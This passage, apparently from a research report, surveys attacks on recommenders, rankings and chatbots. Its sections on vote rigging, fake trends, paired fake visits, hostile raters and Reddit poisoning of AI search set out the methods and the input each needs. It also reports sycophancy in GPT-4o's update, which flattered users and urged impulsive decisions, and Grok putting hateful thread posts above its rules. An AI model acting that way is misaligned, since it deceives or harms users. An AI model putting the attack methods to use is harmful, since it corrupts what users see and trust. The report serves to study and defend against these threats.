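The choice of recommender explains some of the remaining gap. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used fake profiles tuned on WRMF, the matrix factorisation model that Mao and colleagues also used as their substitute. The profiles raised the targets' hit rate, the share of users who saw them in their top ten, by 32% on WRMF, 22% on LightGCN and 16% on a third model. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore lose a third to a half of the effect, far too little to explain a 250-fold difference in the share of fake accounts.

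A seller with a niche product might be satisfied with reaching a few well-chosen customers, but a group that wants to change what most users see would probably need many more accounts. Even 0.05% is 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, and Mao and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how the attack would perform at that scale.

### Measurements on real rankings

Studies of real rankings include attacks on live platforms and tests that put simulated ratings through a platform's published code. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues tracked fake trends on Twitter (*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, 2019). Yang, Gong and Cai manipulated recommendations on YouTube and four other websites (*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, 2017).

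Two newer studies ran their attacks outside the live platforms. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added fake votes to a copy of the real ones. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated hostile raters in X's system for adding context to misleading posts.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Accounts or inputs | Time to effect | Time to fade |
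|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmas and colleagues | Live Twitter trends | A few hundred accounts, one post each | About 5 minutes | Median of 105 minutes on the list |
| Yang and colleagues | Live recommendation lists | 2,400–3,000 fake visits to pairs of items per 12 hours | 24–48 hours | Not reported |
| Min and colleagues | Replay of real votes | 5,000 votes to gain 5 places, 50,000 to gain 21–22 | No clock time | About one place lost when 100,000 ordinary votes arrived |
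| Truong and colleagues | Real algorithm, simulated ratings | 5–20% of raters | No clock time | Not measured |

### Fake trends within five minutes

Twitter's trends list showed the words and phrases popular at that moment and refreshed every five minutes. In the attacks that Elmas and colleagues found in Turkey, a group of accounts posted the same phrase at almost the same time, adding random dictionary words around it to get past the spam filter. They usually deleted the posts within ten minutes. Twitter's algorithm still counted deleted posts, so in 71% of cases the phrase became a trend after the accounts had deleted all of these posts.

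The deletions also let attackers use stolen accounts without the owners noticing. To see how this worked, the researchers signed up an account of their own for a scheme that promised free followers and collected users' passwords. The attackers posted from that account 563 times over six months.

Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. They also stayed longer, for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top ten. About 95% of the attacks succeeded, although the researchers may have missed small attacks that failed.

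Each account posted once per attack, and the researchers' detection rule needed the equivalent of about 400 posts. A later study, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), describes an attack in which 200 accounts posted in the same minute. So a few hundred accounts seem to have been enough, and attackers could reuse them for the next phrase.

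A single fake trend is too brief to count as drift, but repeated attacks changed the trending list for years. In the summer of 2019, an average of 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends were fake. Some fake trends also set off real discussion. One attack promoted a slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out!", which drew wide public attention, and academics later studied it as a spontaneous expression of public opinion.

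The attacks began in 2015. Twitter acknowledged them in July 2019, after Elmas and colleagues had reported them, but they were still happening in February 2021. The trends list counted deleted posts at the time, and Twitter has since become X, so these timings may not apply to today's trends.

### Fake visits to pairs of items

In the 2010s, large websites could build lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" by counting how often people visited two items in the same session. Yang and colleagues give a formula that YouTube's engineers had published for the similarity between items $i$ and $j$:

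$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i w_j}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of sessions that included both items $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their total visits. The system lists the most similar items next to item $i$. An attacker can therefore visit item $i$ and a target item together in repeated sessions until the target enters the list.

The formula shows how many fake visits this takes. Suppose the target has $w_t$ visits, none of them in sessions that included item $i$. Suppose also that a fraction $q$ of the visits to the last item on the list came from such sessions. After $m$ fake paired visits, the target overtakes that item if

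$$\frac{m}{w_t+m} > q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{q\,w_t}{1-q}.$$

A target with 1,000 visits would need 112 paired visits to overtake an item with $q = 10\%$. A less popular target would need fewer, though YouTube excluded items below a minimum number of visits.

Yang and colleagues ran their attacks from one computer and disguised its location with a service that cost about $10 a month. They spent a week estimating how each site worked, then attacked for three weeks. They sent about 2,400 paired visits every 12 hours to YouTube and eBay, and 3,000 to Amazon and Yelp. Because eBay gave more weight to registered users, they created ten fake accounts there. On LinkedIn they used five real accounts.

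The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the visits. By the end of the three weeks, the 20 promoted videos appeared next to an average of more than 200 others each. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared next to more than 20 others. Removing an item from a list took more visits than adding one, because the attacker had to promote several competitors above it.

By then, YouTube's engineers had already described a deep-learning recommender, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. Some recommenders now also update in about a minute, so a delay of one or two days is no longer typical. The underlying idea is less dated than the timing. IndirectAD also pairs two items to make a recommender associate them, although only in offline tests.

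A simple defence from the 2017 paper was to show view counts only as a range. In simulations, hiding the exact figure within a range of 2,000 made attacks about 40% less effective, because the attackers could no longer calculate how many visits they needed.

### Votes that keep their effect

Chatbot Arena shows users two answers from unnamed language models and asks which is better. It calculates each model's score from every vote ever collected, with the same formula that reward models use for paired ratings.

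An attacker who votes only when the target model appears can influence only about 1% of comparisons, because the site has more than 190 models. Min and colleagues found a way to use the other 99%. If the attacker votes against the model ranked just above the target, that model's score falls, and the target may overtake it without taking part in the comparison.

To raise a target model's rank by voting on anonymous answers, an attacker has to work out which models wrote them. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the correct model out of 25 about 79% of the time. The attacker then casts whichever vote most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it.

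The researchers tested the attack on about 1.7 million past votes, targeting a model ranked 92nd out of 129. The table assumes that the attacker always identifies the models correctly.

| Comparisons the attacker takes part in | Places gained by voting only for the target | Places gained by using every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0–1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12–13 | 21–22 |

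In a harder test with 25 models and the imperfect classifier, the two versions of the attack gained averages of five and three places.

The 20 accounts in the earlier example would take 25 days to cast 5,000 votes. An automated group with more accounts could be much faster, unless the site limited their votes.

The effect would fade slowly because each new vote is a tiny part of the total. When 100,000 ordinary votes arrived alongside 20,000 hostile ones, the target lost only about one of the places it had gained. But the site calculates its scores from stored votes, so if it can identify the hostile ones, it can delete them and recalculate. This is much easier than removing hostile ratings from a language model's weights.

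Coordinated accounts are hard to identify. A statistical test could spot one version of the attack, but when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results helped only partly. Even the strictest filter left a gain of six or seven places, compared with nine or ten with little filtering.

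### Hostile raters in Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. To prevent one political side from controlling what appears, the algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. It models each rating as

$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the general tendency to give good ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The last term is large when the rater's bias $f_u$ and the note's bias $f_n$ have the same sign, so good ratings from raters who share the note's bias add little to its estimated helpfulness. The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

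Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The hostile raters marked down helpful notes that had a particular bias and rated all other notes honestly. They began to have an effect at about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they blocked every helpful note they targeted. Other notes were almost unaffected. To block 90% of the targeted notes, hostile raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

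The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who disagree too often with its final decisions. But those decisions depend on the ratings, so a large enough group can change the decisions until its own members look reliable. In a test where hostile raters marked down all helpful notes, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters. The web filter in Kloft and Laskov's study had a similar weakness once it started rejecting honest traffic.

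In the simulation, 5% to 20% of raters meant about 540 to 2,150 accounts. The same share of the 1.15 million raters in X's data up to June 2025 would be 58,000 to 231,000. A group targeting only a few notes might need far fewer accounts, since a note gets about 71 ratings on average, and 5% to 20% of those is 4 to 14. The simulation did not test an attack that narrow.

It did not measure time either, but the system's slowness probably helps attackers. Between January 2021 and January 2025, the average delay before a note appeared on X was 26 hours, by which time most posts are past their peak of attention. Hostile raters therefore have time to act before a note appears, and even delaying it further could serve their purpose.

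The study is more current than the work on Twitter trends. It may also be relevant beyond X, because Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm in the United States, though neither publishes its code or data. The study is a harsh test of the algorithm, which left at least 30% of helpful notes unpublished even without hostile raters.

### Converting steps and votes into hours

A simulated step has no fixed length in real time. CoSimRec's 30 steps would take half an hour on a recommender that updates every minute and a month on one that updates daily. To reproduce the simulation, the group would need to send about 37 fake interactions per update, which is 37 a minute on the faster recommender and 37 a day on the slower one.

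Simulations are more useful for finding out which attacks can work and how much input they need. A researcher can repeat a run without the attack, which nobody can do on a live platform. But the simulated users follow rules the researcher chose. When Li and colleagues replaced their click model for the news data with one fitted to real clicks, the lift rose from 0.085 to 0.102, so the result did not depend entirely on the original rules. They had no such check for the film or music data.

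A replay of real votes gives a more realistic estimate of the input needed, but the past voters can't react to the new ranking, nor can the operator intervene. A live site that noticed thousands of suspicious votes might suspend the accounts long before the attack reached 50,000.

Live measurements give times in hours, but they depend heavily on the platform. On Twitter, fake trends appeared after about five minutes because the platform refreshed its list that often. On YouTube, the 112 paired visits in the earlier example would have taken 34 minutes at the rate Yang and colleagues used, but the recommendation lists took one or two days to change. If YouTube had used the same formula but updated the lists immediately, the attack could have worked within an hour.

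## Chatbots that met hostile users

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later, after it posted many racist and antisemitic tweets. People still cite Tay as proof that hostile users can corrupt a learning system in less than a day, but whether it is proof depends on how much Tay learned from those users and how much it simply repeated at their request.

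### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that, according to Microsoft, Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted links to Tay's account and urged one another to send it racist and antisemitic messages. Within hours of its launch, Tay was repeating such messages, and it eventually produced offensive posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. By the time Microsoft suspended the account, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, or about 100 times a minute. On 24 March a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and the next day Peter Lee, a vice president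 at Microsoft Research, apologised.

Lee's apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability in Tay during its first 24 hours. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but had overlooked this attack. Lee did not describe the vulnerability or estimate how many people took part. Neither he nor eWeek gave the hour of the first offensive tweet, so readers cannot tell from their accounts how long the attackers needed and how long Microsoft took to react.

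### Learning or repeating

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from a simple trick in which a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by a slur, and Tay posted the slur. This required no learning. The tweet appeared at once, and the next user talked to the same Tay as before.

Other tweets are harder to explain. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay may have picked this up from other users earlier that day, which would be drift. It may also have been adapting to that one user, or drawing on the public data Microsoft had trained it on before the launch. A screenshot of the answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would have had to ask Tay the same neutral questions from new accounts at the launch and again several hours later.

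Microsoft's statements fit the idea that Tay was repeating users at least as well as the idea that it was learning from them. Lee wrote about fixing a specific vulnerability, which sounds more like a faulty feature than a model that had absorbed bad data, and the spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Lee expected the AI to get better through interaction, but that could mean engineers would study the conversations and improve it. The best evidence for learning is eWeek's description of Tay moving from parroting users to producing original abuse, but eWeek made no before-and-after comparison.

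Tay is therefore poor evidence about the speed of drift. It shows that a hostile crowd can find a new public chatbot, discover a weakness and force its operator to shut it down within 16 hours, but not how many hostile messages would have changed Tay's answers to everyone else. If Tay wrote one tweet for each message it received, the number of hostile messages was at most about 96,000, a total that also includes every friendly message.

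### A chatbot that kept its weights fixed

BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot Meta put online in August 2022, also drew many hostile users. But Shuster and colleagues designed it to learn in large batches, so its weights did not change during conversations. Users could rate any response thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations, held between 5 August and 17 November 2022, and found that about 30% of participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages. This figure depends on an automatic safety filter and an arbitrary cut-off. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations. The proportion rises to 42% with a cut-off of 2%, and to 47%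 with a cut-off of 1%.

The average conversation had 23 messages. At that length, two flagged messages are enough to pass the 5% cut-off, and one is enough to pass the lower cut-offs. Many of these users were probably just rude or curious about what the chatbot would do. The data don't show how many, if any, were working together.

Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta tested it on a small group of people who came through advertisements, and saw far fewer adversarial conversations than it did after the launch. Press coverage and social media then brought in people who wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. Tay's hostile users similarly surprised Microsoft, whose older chatbot XiaoIce already had some 40 million users in China, an experience Lee described as great. The share of users who are attackers can be much lower in a quiet trial, or in a successful launch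 in another country, than in a later public launch.

Hostile users affected BlenderBot 3 within their own conversations. Paid reviewers judged 2.4% of its messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6% in the others. The weights did not change, so this difference does not measure drift. However, the logs contained more bad responses that could be used in a later training run.

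### How good the users' ratings were

Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to judge a sample of the responses that users had rated. Three judged each response, and the majority verdict counted.

| What the user did | Number of responses | Crowdworkers judged the response good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
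| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |

Users' thumbs-down ratings were unreliable, although their thumbs-up ratings were fairly reliable. Crowdworkers approved of 49% of the responses that users had disliked, a figure that weights the four reasons for a dislike by how often users chose them. Across all ratings, users and crowdworkers disagreed about 30% of the time.

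Most of that disagreement is probably not hostile. People have different tastes, and a user may press the wrong button or dislike a correct answer. Even in adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the responses that users liked, compared with 77% of those that users left unrated. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine.

But the noise makes a small group of attackers harder to spot. When an account disagrees with the paid reviewers on one rating in three, the operator can infer almost nothing about whether its owner means harm.

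### One hundred ratings as a share of a day's feedback

The ratings in the table add up to 107,136. The researchers collected them over 104 days, which gives

$$\frac{107{,}136}{104} \approx 1{,}030 \text{ ratings a day.}$$

In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile ratings were enough to measurably affect a language model. That is about a tenth of the feedback BlenderBot 3 received in one day. The chatbot wrote about 12 messages per conversation, so one person who rated every message could leave 100 ratings in eight or nine conversations.

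The daily figure is approximate, and the true average is probably between 900 and 1,200 ratings. Xu and colleagues say they trained their reward model on 94,428 ratings, but the percentages in their summary statistics imply about 123,000. The launch attracted a lot of attention, so ratings may have arrived much faster in the first few days than in November. The figures also leave out conversations that users chose not to share.

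A bigger problem is that Meta trained on more than one day's feedback at a time. In a batch of 107,000 ratings, 100 hostile ones make up less than 0.1%. The most diluted mixture Hillel and colleagues reported had one hostile rating for every 100 ordinary ones. To match it, attackers would have needed about 1,070 hostile ratings, or roughly ten a day for the whole period. Twenty accounts leaving ten ratings a day each could have supplied them in less than a week.

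They might need far fewer if their share of the ratings on the targeted topic is what matters, which the training experiments left open. Differences in method also limit the comparison. Meta trained a reward model first, whereas Hillel and colleagues trained directly on ratings, and their 100-rating result came from multiple-choice tests. The calculation shows that a handful of people could have supplied the number of ratings that worked in a laboratory, but not that the same number would have changed BlenderBot 3.

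Such a group would also have been hard to see in the totals. An extra 100 hostile ratings in one day would have raised that day's disagreement with the crowdworkers from 30% to about 36%, but would have raised the figure for the whole 104 days by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Separating trolls from helpful users

Meta's researchers expected hostile feedback and looked for ways to remove it. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared filters that evaluate each label alone with filters that also use everything else the same user has contributed.

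A user's history helps an operator filter out trolls without losing many honest users. Suppose a checking model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. Discarding every label it disagrees with would lose 20% of the honest labels and still leave 30% of the troll's. If each user has supplied ten labels, the operator could instead discard users with five or more disagreements. That would remove 95% of the trolls and only 3% of the honest users.

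In the experiments, half of the simulated users were trolls. Each user supplied about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. Ju and colleagues split the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Their most successful filter discarded users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then discarded the remaining users' suspicious labels one by one. They trained a safety classifier on what was left and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

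The table gives the classifier's error rate against two kinds of troll. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and marked them as safe.

| Filter | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
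| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls' data | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, combining the two filters removed most of the avoidable error. It also discarded a lot of good data, since only 54% of the discarded examples came from trolls. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

All three filters in the table made things worse against gaslight trolls. They compare a user's labels with what other users have said about similar messages, and in this test nobody had labelled the subtle insults correctly, so the filters had no basis for flagging the trolls. A coordinated group that praises a false claim about a little-known company would have the same advantage. Such filters are good at catching people who are hostile about everything, but probably much worse at catching a careful campaign on one topic.

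They also need enough ratings from each account. Only 19% of BlenderBot 3's conversations included any rating, and those averaged about two and a half. In the earlier example, if each user gave only two labels, discarding users when the model disagrees with both would catch only 49% of the trolls. Attackers can therefore protect themselves by spreading their ratings over many accounts.

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. A filter that combined each message's score with the average score of the user's other messages found bad messages more accurately than one that used only the message's own score. This is evidence that real trolls tend to send bad messages repeatedly. But the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not dishonest ratings, which may be harder to find.

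### What BlenderBot 3x learned

Xu and colleagues applied a similar user-level filter to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before training a reward model on them. The filter raised the model's accuracy, measured as agreement with crowdworkers on test responses, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on only about 1,900 crowdworker labels reached 82.5%, higher than one trained on some 79,000 unfiltered user ratings. With 19,000 crowdworker labels, adding the user ratings raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

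The comparison favours the crowdworkers because they also supplied the test labels. User ratings may contain information about what users want that this test can't measure. Still, an operator who can pay for a few thousand labels may lose little by giving user ratings a very small weight. An attacker who has only the rating buttons would then have much less influence.

To train the new model, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used the reward model and an updated safety filter to label the chatbot's past responses as good or bad. If a user had sent unsafe messages, they did not use any of the chatbot's responses to that user as good examples. They repeated the process three times, adding responses from the latest version of the model after each round.

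Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's responses good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three, while the share of inappropriate responses fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. In a live test, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of the new model's responses, compared with 2.1% of the old one's.

A chatbot can learn from a crowd that includes many hostile people and still improve, but the results don't show that it can resist a coordinated attack. Nobody planted a known attack in the data to see whether it survived. The crowdworkers judged responses from 213 conversations with safe subject matter, where a false claim about one company would probably not have come up.

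Higher-quality responses were also not reliably safer. In tests with a smaller version of the model, the reward model's labels improved the quality of responses, but the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations fell from 64% to 60%. That share exceeded 99% only after the researchers added examples of when to decline a subject. The model then declined too often, so they also added examples of when not to decline.

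All three rounds used feedback from the original deployment, so hostile users could not react to one version and then rate the next. The BlenderBot 3x results therefore can't show whether small errors would accumulate over repeated updates, which Ju and colleagues also call an open question.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users who mention it on X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the replies were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

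xAI attributed Grok's hateful posts to a faulty update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update added old instructions to the system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. One instruction was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok prioritized earlier posts in a thread over its own rules, and when those posts were hateful, its replies often were too.

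A copy of xAI's full statement, on the web page *groks instructies*, puts the shutdown at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July. The fault was therefore live for a little over 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay was. Staff first noticed the bad replies that morning, so detection took at most 13 hours, and they disabled Grok at least three hours later. They did so because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that users exploited the fault more once they discovered it.

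The fault was in the instructions, not the model's weights, and deleting the instructions was part of the repair. But a few days later, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly right, because a bad instruction can bring out behaviour that a model has already learned from its training data.

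On 8 July, the operator's own update changed Grok for everyone, and users' posts influenced replies only in their own threads, so the episode was not drift. The next failure was closer to it. Grok 4, the next version, had no surname, so when people asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" jokes. xAI described this problem in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 15 July, a week after the original failure. Public posts about Grok's earlier bad answers had begun to affect the answers other people got, without any retraining and probably without anyone planning it. xAI then changed the system prompt again to address the problem.

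### A false death in a search engine

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai try to mislead AI systems by posting absurd false news in the hope that AI companies will collect it. The group started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews calls the group r/poison.

One of their running jokes was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A later version added that Vance had bitten Donald Trump, who died of the disease on 7 June. When people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI summary stated that he was. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said its system had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer.

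AdNews says the language model absorbed the story, but the citations suggest that the story came from a web search. The joke seems to have spread from Reddit to WKNA49 and from there to the summary. Excluding Reddit would therefore not reliably block such attacks, because a copy on another site can still get through.

The database dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days after Trump's supposed death. If the posts about Trump appeared around 7 June, the false answer appeared within 18 days. The delay may have been much shorter, because the database doesn't record when DuckDuckGo first gave the answer. It could have been as short as the delay for the hot-dog article in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which reached chatbots in under 24 hours, but this incident can't show whether a joke on Reddit usually spreads that fast.

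Companies use the same methods to sell products. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence ChatGPT's and Google's answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such marketing works much like poisoning. It is also harder to notice, because a recommendation for a real product looks far less suspicious than a claim that a president has died.

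Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. But it took no action against r/poisonai because it regards the group as obvious satire. An AI system that retrieves only one sentence from the group may miss satire that a human reader would recognize.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports gives a reliable number of attackers. Microsoft mentioned only "a subset of people". Meta counted adversarial conversations, and one person could have held dozens of them. The 46,000 followers of r/poisonai include people who only read the jokes. The false Trump story may have needed just a few authors and one website.

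It is also usually unclear how much hostile input it took to change the system's output. The hot-dog case is an exception, because it took a single article. For Tay and DuckDuckGo, outsiders can see the bad output but not the amount of hostile input behind it. Operators could often work this out from their logs, but they have little reason to publish information that could help the next attacker.

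Failed attempts are the largest gap in the incident record. Members of r/poisonai also claimed that blue whales are orange and that American regulators had classified soy lattes as bean soup. The rabies story made the news because it worked, but the record doesn't show how many stories the group tried. One success in five attempts would be alarming, while one in five thousand would suggest that most systems ignore such posts.

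The reported times are biased as well. Journalists are more likely to notice sudden, shocking failures, so slow drift is probably missing from the record, especially if it favours a product or a political view. But delays in detection can also make an attack look slower than it was. Tay's first offensive reply may have come minutes after the first hostile message, and most of the 16 hours may have been the time Microsoft took to act.

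There is no clear evidence that a coordinated group changed a chatbot's weights through ratings in any of these incidents. The best-documented case of ratings making a deployed chatbot worse is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and those ratings came from ordinary users.

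## What companies' release records show about timing

OpenAI and Cursor have both described how user feedback made a live model worse, though neither case involved a known attacker. OpenAI described its case after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, went wrong. Cursor described its case in March 2026, when it explained how it retrains its coding model on live use every few hours.

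### Five days in April 2025

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users complained right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

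OpenAI published the dates a few days later:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Time since the release began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update | – |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release | 1 day |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and changed the system prompt late that night | 3 days |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version | 4 days |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback | About 5 days |

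OpenAI detected the problem three days after the release began and two days after it finished. The new system prompt then removed much of the harm within hours. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Few operators could expect to notice a problem this quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault appeared in many kinds of conversations. A false claim about one small company would reach far fewer people, and most of them wouldn't know it was false.

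### How the ratings tipped the balance

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer one point more than a flattering one, and each of two changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.6 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points, so testing each change separately would find nothing wrong. But together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it.

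The two accounts differ on how much the ratings mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff blamed the shift on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI said only, in its early assessment, that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account gives the number of ratings or the period over which OpenAI collected them, so the episode can't be used to estimate how much feedback it takes to cause such a shift.

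The OpenAI case shows that user ratings can help change a model's manner towards everyone in a single update. OpenAI's decision to give the ratings weight triggered the change. Users had probably preferred agreeable answers for a long time before that.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. One was offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results were generally good, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the AI company Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Another check, safety evaluations, could block a release, but these focused on people trying to misuse the model and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

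The third check was an A/B test, a live comparison in which a small share of users get the new version. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful for this test. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

OpenAI's A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward had also trained the model to earn good ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval in a harmful way would pass. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the training had gone well.

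A/B tests are also poor at finding narrow changes. Suppose a hostile group made a chatbot give a false answer in one conversation in 10,000. Even if everyone who got that answer pressed thumbs-down, the share of conversations with a thumbs-down would rise by 0.01 percentage points, which would be easy to miss.

The fourth check came closest to catching the problem. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because the measurements were good. The company has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look positive.

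### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

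OpenAI had an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said.

OpenAI removed the most blatant version of the fault in five days, while a milder one stayed in service for about four months. OpenAI chose to leave the milder version in service for much of that time, since it knew by the end of April that GG was too flattering. Even so, a company might take closer to four months than five days to respond to an attack that changed its model gradually, because no single update would provoke a wave of complaints.

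### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, including its own coding model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on live use, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work. Composer usually gets this feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.
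2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. If performance has not dropped significantly, the checkpoint goes live.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, very little of which is spent copying the weights. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks said that sending an update to distant servers usually takes less than a minute, and that the servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it. He was describing training on simulated tasks, but Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said the live training uses the same technology.

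Cursor updates its model so often because this kind of training works best on responses from the latest version. Training on older responses makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped being useful.

Five hours is the fastest pace, not the average, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints fail the tests. The intended improvements were modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

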